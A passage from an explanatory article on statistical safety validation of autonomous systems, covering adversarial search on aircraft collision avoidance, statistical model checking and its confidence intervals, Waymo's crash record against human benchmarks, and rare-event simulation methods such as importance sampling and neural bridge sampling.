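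The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side in identical simulators and rewarded the adversary for making one fail while the other succeeded. They searched from 2,700 starting situations in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each situation. They found 28 runs, from 10 starting situations, in which only ACAS X had a collision, and 39 runs, from 22 starting situations, in which only TCAS did. Several runs from the same start can be variations on one failure, so the number of starting situations is probably the better comparison.

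The two systems also failed in different ways. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots unnecessary instructions but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions at a bad moment. In one run, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times as the pilots followed each instruction a few seconds late. Random simulation had already shown that ACAS X was safer overall, and the side-by-side search showed its developers the situations in which it did worse than TCAS.

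In most of these failures, the aircraft turned towards each other or the intruder changed its vertical speed. The hybrid-systems proof assumes that neither happens, so the counterexamples do not contradict it. Lee and colleagues could rank failures by likelihood, which the proof does not allow, but they could not show that any region of the sky was safe.

### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the adversary found no collision. Lee and colleagues say that in each case, either no collision was possible from the starting position or the search missed one. Their results don't show which explanation is correct.

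The 2,000 failed attempts in such an encounter can't be counted as 2,000 clean runs to calculate a bound on the violation probability. The formula requires independent runs from the operating distribution, but the adversary chose each run based on the earlier ones. If it got stuck in an unpromising branch, thousands of attempts could be minor variations on the same harmless flight. Monte Carlo tree search approaches the best answer as the number of rounds grows without limit, but that gives no guarantee after 2,000 rounds.

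Random simulation, by contrast, can support a bound on the probability of failure when it finds no failures, but it is poor at finding rare ones. When Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time as the adversary, it found no collisions in the 100 encounters. An empty result from Bak and Tran's backward search could serve as a proof because the search covered every rounded state. That coverage required equations for the aircraft's motion and access to the networks.

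A search of a black box can also support a guarantee if the tester knows something more about the system. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) assumes a Lipschitz constant for robustness, much as the inspector did for the delivery robot's stopping point. With that assumption, the search yields a lower bound on the probability that the system meets its specification.

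That assumption is hard to justify for collision avoidance. Near the boundary between two instructions, a tiny change in position can turn "climb" into "descend" and abruptly change the closest distance between the aircraft. A tester who estimates the constant from runs on one side of the boundary will get a figure that is too low, and the guarantee will fail where ACAS X changes its advice.

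## Judging a black box from recorded runs: the 2004 proposal and the reply

An inspector who cannot justify a Lipschitz constant, or any other fact about a system's structure, can still use *statistical model checking*. The inspector samples runs, checks each trace against the specification, and counts how many satisfy it. From that count, the inspector infers whether the satisfaction probability q, which is one minus the violation probability, exceeds a required threshold.

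Younes and Simmons proposed a statistical verification method in 2002 for systems that a tester can run on demand. *Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) proposed one for systems for which only a fixed set of recorded traces is available. Younes objected that the new method could not guarantee any particular error rate, and the two sides disagreed about how far a verdict from recorded runs can be trusted.

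### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Suppose the delivery robot must satisfy its specification in at least 99% of runs. No practical number of runs can distinguish a robot with q = 0.99 from one with q = 0.98999. The inspector therefore picks an *indifference region* around the threshold, such as 0.985 to 0.995, where either verdict is acceptable. A robot with q of 0.995 or more should pass, a robot with q of 0.985 or less should fail, and the inspector accepts a 1% chance of error in each case.

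The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald published in 1945, compares how well the two ends of the region explain the runs so far. After s satisfactory runs and f violations, the inspector calculates

R = (0.985^s × 0.015^f) / (0.995^s × 0.005^f).

Each satisfactory run multiplies R by 0.985/0.995, or about 0.99, and each violation multiplies it by 3. If α is the permitted chance of failing a good robot and β the permitted chance of passing a bad one, the robot passes once R falls to β/(1 − α) and fails once R reaches (1 − β)/α. With α and β both at 0.01, these limits are 1/99 and 99. The inspector makes another run as long as R is between the limits.

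Every sequence of runs that ends in a pass is at least 99 times as probable for a robot with q = 0.995 as for one with q = 0.985. Summed over all such sequences, the worse robot's chance of passing is at most 1/99 of the better one's, so it is at most 1/99, slightly above 1%. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of failing a good robot. An inspector who wants each chance to be at most 1% can use 1/100 and 100 as the limits.

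If no run violates the specification, the robot passes after

n ≥ ln 99 / ln(0.995/0.985) = 4.595 / 0.0101, or 455 runs.

Each violation adds about 109 satisfactory runs to that requirement, and the robot fails if it commits five violations within the first 93 runs. A robot with q = 0.995 needs about 1,000 runs on average. Robots with q near 0.991 need the most, about 2,000, because their runs favour neither end of the region.

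Unlike the zero-failure bound, Wald's test allows for extra runs after a violation, since the argument about R covers sequences of every length.

### Why an estimate needs 106,000 runs

An inspector might instead want to know the value of q. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is always enough to put the observed proportion within a distance w of q, with confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2w²).

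For w = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, this is 5.298 / 0.00005, or about 106,000 runs.

After 455 clean runs, the inspector has good evidence that the robot is on the right side of the indifference region, but cannot tell whether q is 0.996 or 0.99999. The 106,000 runs estimate q to within 0.005 whatever its value, even near 0.5, where results vary most from run to run. But that may not be precise enough to show whether the robot meets the 99% threshold. If the estimate is 0.992, for example, q could be above or below 0.99.

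Stopping early accounts for only a small part of the difference. A test of the same two hypotheses with the number of runs fixed in advance would need about 2,000. Hoeffding's formula also requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for an estimate within 0.01 at 95% confidence, the formula requires 18,445 runs, while the Clopper–Pearson interval requires at most 9,701.

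### Traces from a system nobody can restart

Wald's test requires a fresh run whenever the evidence is inconclusive, but Sen and colleagues pointed out that engineers often cannot produce one. Large systems combine equipment and software from many vendors, so nobody has a complete model to simulate. A meaningful experiment on a network may involve thousands of routers, so engineers would have to deploy the network before measuring it. Once it is running, they cannot restart it from a chosen state and have only the traces it has already produced.

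Sen and colleagues therefore work from a fixed set. Suppose the robot's owner hands over a log of 1,000 runs, of which 996 satisfy the specification. The proportion is above 99%, so the verdict is that the robot meets the threshold. The method also reports a *p-value*, the probability that a robot exactly at the threshold would do at least this well:

Σ_{i=996..1000} C(1000,i) · 0.99^i · 0.01^(1000−i) ≈ 0.029.

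If only 992 runs had satisfied the specification, the verdict would be the same, but the p-value would be 0.33, which is very weak evidence. If fewer than 990 had, the verdict would be "violated", and the p-value would be the probability that a robot at the threshold would do that badly or worse.

The method also covers specifications that nest one probability requirement inside another. In one test case, a robot crossing a grid must reach the far corner in time with probability at least 0.9. Until it gets there, it must have at least a 0.5 probability of contacting its base station soon. To check the second condition at a given state, the researchers' program, VeStA, collects every trace that passes through that state and looks at what happened next. When some states appear in too few traces for a verdict, VeStA counts the unclear cases against whichever conclusion it is testing. If it can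 then support neither conclusion, it returns "don't know".

The grid robot met its specification on grids up to 13 squares wide. Near that size, where the true probability was close to 0.9, VeStA needed far more traces to reach a p-value of about 10^−8. Sen and colleagues reported that VeStA ran faster than an existing sequential-testing tool in two other cases, a polling server and a pair of queues. All three cases were simulations of known models, used in place of deployed systems.

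### The reply

In *“Black-Box” Probabilistic Verification*, Younes (2004) objected that a p-value describes one set of observations, not the reliability of the test. A robot with q = 0.995 could easily produce a log with four violations in 1,000 runs, which gives a p-value of 0.029, or eight, which gives 0.33. Nobody can therefore guarantee a particular p-value before seeing the log.

The p-value also does not limit how often the procedure gives a false verdict. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and a system with q = 0.899 supplies 100 traces. About 57% of the time, at least 90 of them will satisfy the specification, and the method will wrongly report that the system meets the threshold. Many of those verdicts will come with a large p-value, so the reader can see that the evidence is weak, but the error rate is still 57%. In Wald's test, by contrast, the inspector sets the error rate before the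 first run.

Younes published a toned-down version of the reply the following year as *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems*. It gives an example of what can go wrong when recordings end too early. A system must switch on within 100 seconds with probability at least 0.9, but its true probability is only 0.63. All 100 traces stop before 50 seconds. The system has switched on in 39 of them, and the other 61 are undecided. An analyst who discards the undecided traces sees 39 successes out of 39 and concludes, with a p-value of 0.016, that the system meets its requirement. If the analyst keeps them, the p-value for that conclusion could be anywhere from 0.00003 to almost 1, so the analyst can't tell from the traces whether the system meets its requirement. Sen and colleagues had assumed that every trace was long enough to judge.

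Younes also found a hidden assumption in the treatment of nested probabilities. VeStA treats all visits to a state as interchangeable, however the system got there. That is valid for a *Markov chain*, a system whose future depends only on its present state, but a black box may not be one. Two delivery robots may be at the same distance from the wall and moving at the same speed, while one has hot brakes from an hour of hard use. Unless the log records brake temperature, the traces of one robot are a poor basis for predicting how the other will behave.

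Younes also rejected the speed comparison. Sen had confirmed in a personal communication that the researchers chose VeStA's sample sizes by hand, after earlier trials. A sequential test determines how many runs it needs as it goes, so comparing the two running times leaves out the work of choosing VeStA's sample sizes.

### What the dispute settled

The best argument for Sen and colleagues is that they addressed systems that nobody can restart. The older method, sequential testing with a fixed error rate, gives no answer for such systems. Recorded traces also come from the real system, so there is no simulation gap. Their paper acknowledges the main weakness, stating that VeStA cannot bound its error and that the p-value depends on the sample.

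Younes accepted that judging a system from recorded runs alone was a real problem. The reply gives a corrected algorithm that handles unfinished traces and states the Markov assumption explicitly, but it too reports a p-value and does not guarantee an error bound in advance. Younes called the two approaches "complementary rather than competing". Sequential testing is appropriate when the system can be simulated, and the p-value when only a log is available. The objections about unfinished traces, hidden assumptions and speed are sound, but a method that works from logs is still needed.

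A fixed log can support an error rate chosen in advance if the analyst is willing to give no verdict in some cases. Under the rule Budde and colleagues describe, the analyst calculates a confidence interval for q, passes the system if the whole interval lies above the threshold, fails it if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise answers "unknown". A 95% interval then leads to a false verdict at most 5% of the time, though the analyst cannot control how often the answer is "unknown". For the log with 996 satisfactory runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.9898 to 0.9989, so the answer is "unknown". With 997, the robot would have passed.

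None of these methods can correct for an unrepresentative log. Younes notes that the analyst has to trust whoever supplies the traces. If the owner's software saves a run only when the robot completes its delivery, the log will omit many of the failures, and a longer log will give a smaller p-value for the wrong conclusion.

### Confidence intervals that fail too often

The "unknown" rule works only if a 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. The proportion of intervals that do so is called *coverage*. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its coverage never falls below the stated level, whatever the true probability. Some methods reach 95% only on average over all possible probabilities, so for some systems their coverage is below 95%.

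The textbook Wald interval is the observed proportion plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. Suppose q = 0.99 and the inspector makes 100 runs. There is a 37% chance that all 100 are clean, in which case the estimated error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 1. The nominal 95% interval therefore excludes the true value more than a third of the time, at a value of q in the range that matters for safety.

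| Method | Does it keep its stated coverage? |
|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, number of runs fixed in advance | Yes |
| Hoeffding (also called the Okamoto bound) | Yes, but with more runs than necessary |
| Wald, Wilson score, Agresti–Coull | No |
| Wilson with continuity correction | Falls slightly short at high confidence levels, for probabilities near 0 or 1 |
| Wald, recalculated after each run until narrow enough (Chow–Robbins) | No |
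| Clopper–Pearson, recalculated after each run until narrow enough | No |
| Chen's sequential method | Yes in experiments, but without a complete proof |

The Clopper–Pearson interval loses its coverage guarantee when a program checks it repeatedly and stops once it is narrow enough. The interval is narrower when the observed proportion is close to 0 or 1, so the program tends to stop when chance has pushed the proportion towards an extreme.

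Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current tools. Of the eight tools that could calculate an interval from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method. Of the ten that could keep sampling until they reached a chosen precision, only two used a sound method. The widely used tool UPPAAL SMC, for example, used Clopper–Pearson for both, although it is sound only for a fixed number of runs.

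The researchers also measured coverage in practice by calculating thousands of 95% intervals for each of 44 problems about average quantities, such as a running time or a number of messages. With 1,000 runs per interval, the normal approximation fell significantly short of 95% coverage on 10 problems, and its worst coverage was 91%. Chow–Robbins fell significantly short on 16, and its worst coverage was 72%. Many published results are therefore probably close to their stated confidence, but a reader cannot tell which ones from the confidence level alone.

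### Averages, quantiles and bad cases

A pass rate does not show how bad the failures are. A robot that stops 49 centimetres from the wall and one that hits it at full speed each count as one violation. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to *quantiles*, such as the minimum distance the robot keeps from the wall in 95% of runs, and to *conditional value-at-risk*, the average distance in the worst 5% of runs.

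They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which concerns the whole distribution of a measured quantity. For every distance x, let F(x) be the true proportion of runs in which the robot comes within x of the wall, and let F̂(x) be the proportion in k recorded runs. With confidence 1 − δ, the two differ at every x simultaneously by at most

Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2k)).

With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, Δ is about 0.043. The inspector draws a band extending that distance above and below the recorded curve and reads off the best and worst values that any curve inside the band allows. Because one band covers every x, the inspector can read many quantiles and averages from it without lowering the confidence level.

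In one example, which has 17 billion states, a collector draws coupons until the set is complete. With 100 simulated runs, the method placed the 0.3-quantile between 9 and 11 draws, and with 1,000 runs between 10 and 11. It placed the average over the lowest 30% between 4.56 and 10.14 with 100 runs, and between 7.28 and 9.21 with 1,000. For the overall average, the method gave only a lower bound, because a very rare and very long run could raise the average by any amount without appearing in the sample.

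The band needs many runs to cover extreme cases. It gives no useful bound on the worst 0.1% of runs until Δ falls below 0.001, which takes about 1.8 million runs at 95% confidence. An inspector interested only in that quantile needs far fewer runs with the zero-failure bound. After 2,995 independent runs, the inspector can be 95% confident that the robot keeps at least the smallest recorded distance in at least 99.9% of runs.

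### Choices without probabilities

Sampling requires a probability for everything that varies, but some choices have no given probability. The designer of a robot may know that a pedestrian can step left or right, but not how often. Computer scientists call such choices *nondeterministic*. A model checker considers every possibility, whereas a simulator has to pick one. The usual approach is to pick uniformly at random, as Budde and colleagues did when they converted models with such choices for their experiments.

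Suppose a pedestrian steps left or right ten times, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences leads to a collision. If the pedestrian chooses each step uniformly at random, the probability q of avoiding a collision is about 0.999, so the robot will almost certainly pass Wald's test for a 99% threshold. A pedestrian who habitually walks that one sequence will be hit every time. The test result is correct for pedestrians who choose at random, but it puts no bound on the risk for others, and more runs will not change that. Some tools also test a sample of strategies for making the choices, which can reveal a dangerous strategy but cannot show that none exists.

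### Properties without a deadline

A recording that stops too early cannot show whether a run satisfies a rule without a deadline, such as "the robot eventually reaches its charger". The algorithm in the reply accepts such rules, but Younes expected the results to be highly uncertain because so many recordings would leave the rule undecided.

A simulator can sometimes end a run early by detecting that the system has entered a group of states it can never leave. Establishing this from samples requires some knowledge of the system's internals, such as a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition, because samples can easily miss an exit that the system takes once in a million steps. The simulator must also store the states already visited, which removes one of the main advantages of sampling for very large systems.

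Averages over unlimited time are harder still. Budde and colleagues prove that for a finite Markov chain, one can calculate a point after which the rest of a run hardly affects the average. For a chain with only five states, in which every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.05, their formula puts that point more than 500 million steps into the run. The delivery robot's four-second deadline avoids this problem, but a bound on violations of that rule covers only those four seconds.

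## Driverless cars: counting miles and simulating rare crashes

The public wants to know how often a driverless car will hurt or kill someone over years of driving, so testers count miles instead of runs. Because fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers, showing that a driverless car causes fewer of them takes an enormous number of miles. Companies have collected miles by putting cars on public roads, and researchers have built simulations in which dangerous situations occur far more often than in real traffic.

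### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. They treated each mile as one independent run and applied the zero-failure bound:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

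A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a single death would mean driving further. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for two more demanding tasks, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

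| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

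To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would require 8.8 billion miles of driving at the death rate for human drivers. At the distances in the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release, and that still holds. The one company that has since driven hundreds of millions of miles did so mainly by carrying passengers, after it had decided that its cars were safe enough.

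### What one fleet's record shows

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their calculation applies only if nobody died, and Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes.

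The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and intervals below are calculated from the company's published percentages, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
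| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Three crashes are enough for a firm conclusion in the last row because the difference from the human figure is so large. If the true average for that distance were more than 8.8 crashes, three or fewer would occur less than 2.5% of the time. Even 8.8 crashes would be only 15% of the human figure.

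The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less control over whether the car behind hits it. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the figures were 9 and 13, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance is also hard to rule out for small fleets in single cities. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

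Researchers outside the company have reached similar conclusions. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road-safety regulator, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%).

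Fifty million miles were not enough to settle some questions, such as whether Waymo's cars crash with cyclists less often than human drivers do. The cars had been in three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, and the interval for their crash rate ran from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. By June 2026, Waymo reported nine cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

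A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covered 7.1 million miles and found that its cars had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Their next study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Public data don't allow such comparisons for other fleets, because companies have to report crashes but not miles. IIHS notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily.

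Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. Figures from Teoh and colleagues give a rough idea of how close it is. Human drivers in the same cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash, whereas they counted deaths. At the higher rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no fatal crashes over that distance about 0.25% of the time, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. Whether the evidence passes the usual 5% test therefore depends on one or two crashes, including any in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo car.

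### Which drivers, which roads, which software

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe", since the average reflects only how people drive, not how well they could. Waymo replies that it aims to measure the effect of replacing current driving, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. It also cites a comparison with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

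How the human benchmark is calculated matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report, and it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they have a large effect. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the unadjusted rate of 1.27. The second comparison is too harsh on Waymo because it counts every injury crash that Waymo reports, but only the human crashes that reached the police. Waymo's rate is lower in both comparisons, but the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact percentage.

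Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage broken down by speed limit. Analysts raise a related objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The time of day probably makes Waymo's record look worse. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says the share of its driving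 done overnight is about four times the average person's, and crash rates are higher then. The record is therefore good evidence about the streets where the cars already drive, but weak evidence about driving on freeways or in snow.

Waymo has also changed its software many times during the count. Under a strict reading of statistical testing, the count restarts with each version. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes such a test, based on the car-safety standard ISO 21448. The standard uses the same zero-failure formula as Kalra and Paddock, and after a sufficiently serious event the engineers must modify the car and start a new test. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its versions. It argues that researchers routinely do so for other safety technologies, that most of the miles are recent, and that it assesses each version separately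 before release.

Pooling is less of a problem for injuries than for deaths. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new version must drive about 14 million miles without one to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than they are. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can cover that distance within weeks or months. But Waymo does not publish its results by version, so outsiders cannot do the calculation.

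School buses show how a fault can survive a software update without appearing in crash statistics. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. The company told the regulator that it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. In November 2026, the regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the regulator had counted took place after the fix. The query is not a finding that the fix failed. Passing a school bus counts as a crash only if the car hits someone, so even a perfect crash record would not show that the cars obey this rule.

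### Failure rates too low to test

The difficulty is older than driverless cars. Engineers who design flight-control computers commonly aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing could establish such a rate. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the zero-failure bound requires three times that much testing.

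Building several versions of the program and letting them vote does not reduce the testing needed. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the versions may fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. With independent failures, two versions that each failed once in 100,000 hours would almost never fail together. To show that joint failures are rare enough, the engineers would have to observe the combined system for as long as before.

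Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a clean record should lead someone to believe. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ, so that all values seem equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the observer's probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of another t hours without a failure is then

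∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2.

A thousand hours without a failure thus justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free. To be confident about a billion hours, a tester must observe billions of hours of operation or have prior knowledge of the system's reliability.

Prior evidence can replace a great deal of driving. Suppose design reviews and track tests have left two possibilities, a good car that would cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and a bad one that would cause 2. The chance of 100 million miles without a death is e^(−0.5), or 61%, for the good car and e^(−2), or 14%, for the bad one. Driving that far without a death therefore multiplies the odds that the car is good by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Someone who was 50% sure beforehand is now 82% sure, and someone who was 90% sure is now 98% sure. Getting from 82% to 98% by driving alone would take another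 146 million miles without a death.

The engineers have to justify the 90% by some means other than the miles driven. The calculation also depends on how far apart the two possible rates are. If they were 1.0 and 1.2, the same 100 million miles would multiply the odds by only 1.2. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes research that revisits Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way. Its author considers the approach more realistic, since nobody would put a car on the road without evidence that it was safe, but warns that strong claims remain hard to prove.

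### Making rare events common

Simulation is one source of such evidence. A simulator can cover millions of miles overnight, but if situations occur as often as they do on real roads, nearly all of those miles are uneventful. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more frequent, then reweights the results to correct for the change.

Let x describe everything that varies in a run, such as the weather and what the other drivers do. Let p(x) be its probability in real traffic, and let F(x) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is the sum of F(x)p(x) over all x. Multiplying and dividing by any other distribution q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

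P(crash) = Σ F(x) p(x) = Σ F(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x).

The right-hand side is the average of F(x)·p(x)/q(x) when the situations come from q. The tester can therefore draw N situations from q and calculate

estimate = (1/N) Σ F(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

If the tester makes a situation more frequent, each crash in it counts for proportionally less than one crash. The average is correct as long as q, the distribution the tester samples from, gives some chance to every situation that can cause a crash.

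Suppose a simulated car crashes only if the car ahead brakes hard, which happens in one run in 1,000, and the road is wet, which independently happens in one run in 100. The crash probability is 0.00001. The tester makes each event happen in half of all runs, so a quarter of the runs end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of

(0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004.

If 240 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, the estimate is 240 × 0.00004 / 1,000 = 0.0000096. The typical error is about 5.5% of the true value. Plain random simulation would need about 33 million runs to be that precise.

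This example makes the method look good because the tester already knew what causes crashes. Suppose the car also crashes whenever low sun blinds its camera, which happens in one run in 20,000. The true crash probability is then about 0.00006. If the tester doesn't make low sun more frequent, there is a 95% chance that it will not occur in 1,000 runs, and the estimate will again be close to 0.00001, with a misleadingly small margin of error. If low sun does occur once, there is a one-in-four chance that the road is dry and the car ahead doesn't brake hard. The crash then has a weight of about 4 and pushes the estimate up to 0.004, nearly 70 times too high. Otherwise its weight is at most 0.04, and the estimate stays too low. Almost every individual estimate is therefore wrong, even though the estimator is correct on average.

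### Approaching a crash in stages

*Multilevel splitting* does not require the tester to know in advance what causes crashes. It only needs a score for how close each run came to one, such as the smallest gap between the cars. The tester runs 1,000 random simulations and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps. The program copies these and changes them at random, accepting only changes that keep the gap below the new limit and respect the probabilities of real traffic. This yields 1,000 new runs, all of them fairly close calls. The program again keeps the closest tenth and repeats the process until the limit reaches zero. If that takes five rounds, the crash probability is about

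0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

No step has to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten. The method works badly when close calls do not lead to crashes. A car that keeps a wide gap until the sun blinds its camera would look safe at every early stage, and the program would discard runs that would have ended in a crash.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the strict limits with gradual ones. Let f(x) be the safety score of a run, with failure at or below γ. At stage k, the method gives each situation the weight

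p(x) · exp(−β_k · max(0, f(x) − γ)).

At the start β is zero, and the weights are the probabilities of real traffic. As β grows, a safe run loses weight according to its safety margin, while failures keep their full weight, so the total weight shrinks from stage to stage. The failure probability is the product of the ratios of each total to the previous one, multiplied by the share of failures in the final sample.

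The program estimates each ratio from runs at both neighbouring stages, using a "bridge" distribution that lies between them. The estimate is accurate when the two stages overlap, so a neural network learns to reshape each stage into a standard bell curve, which brings them closer together. The program also uses the gradient of the score, which indicates how to change a situation to make it more dangerous. The authors tested the method on simulated rockets, a toy car that has to climb a hill, and two programs that drive a racing car from images. They gave each method the same number of simulator runs and recorded the mean squared relative error over ten trials:

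| System | Failure probability | Random sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket 1 | 0.000023 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 0.00024 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Hill-climbing car | 0.000016 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.095 |
| Racing program A | about 0.000025 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing program B | about 0.0000095 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

With random sampling, this error halves when the number of runs doubles. Random sampling would therefore need about 108 times as many runs to match neural bridge sampling for Rocket 1, but only five to eight times as many for the racing programs. In theory, the advantage of neural bridge sampling grows as failures become rarer. In another test with a simple formula, random sampling was better for failures more common than about one in 1,000.

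The two racing programs had nearly equal average scores, 903 and 899, but A was more than twice as likely to do extremely badly. For the hill-climbing car, other researchers had proved that its neural-network controller would reach its target score from a range of positions if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and it missed the target about once in 60,000 runs. Splitting did worse than random sampling here because the failures lay in a thin, irregular region that its copied runs explored poorly.

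### Training the traffic to be dangerous

In traffic, the situation x consists of every decision by every other driver, so nobody can choose a good q by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose q. The other cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at critical moments the network raises the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the car under test. Importance weights then correct the crash rate for these raised probabilities, so the method estimates how often crashes would occur, which falsification does not.

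Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because the few moments of driving that matter get lost among the harmless ones. The researchers removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense". They tested a real automated car on physical tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic, and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. Using a real car removes errors in simulating its brakes and steering, but a model still generates the other drivers' behaviour.

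### Errors that no number of runs can fix

All of these methods take the traffic distribution p(x) as given. Suppose the tester assumes that drivers brake hard in one run out of 1,000, but they actually do so in three. The crash probability in the earlier example is then 0.00003, but importance sampling will still return 0.00001, however many runs the tester makes. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and real distributions could lead to overconfidence.

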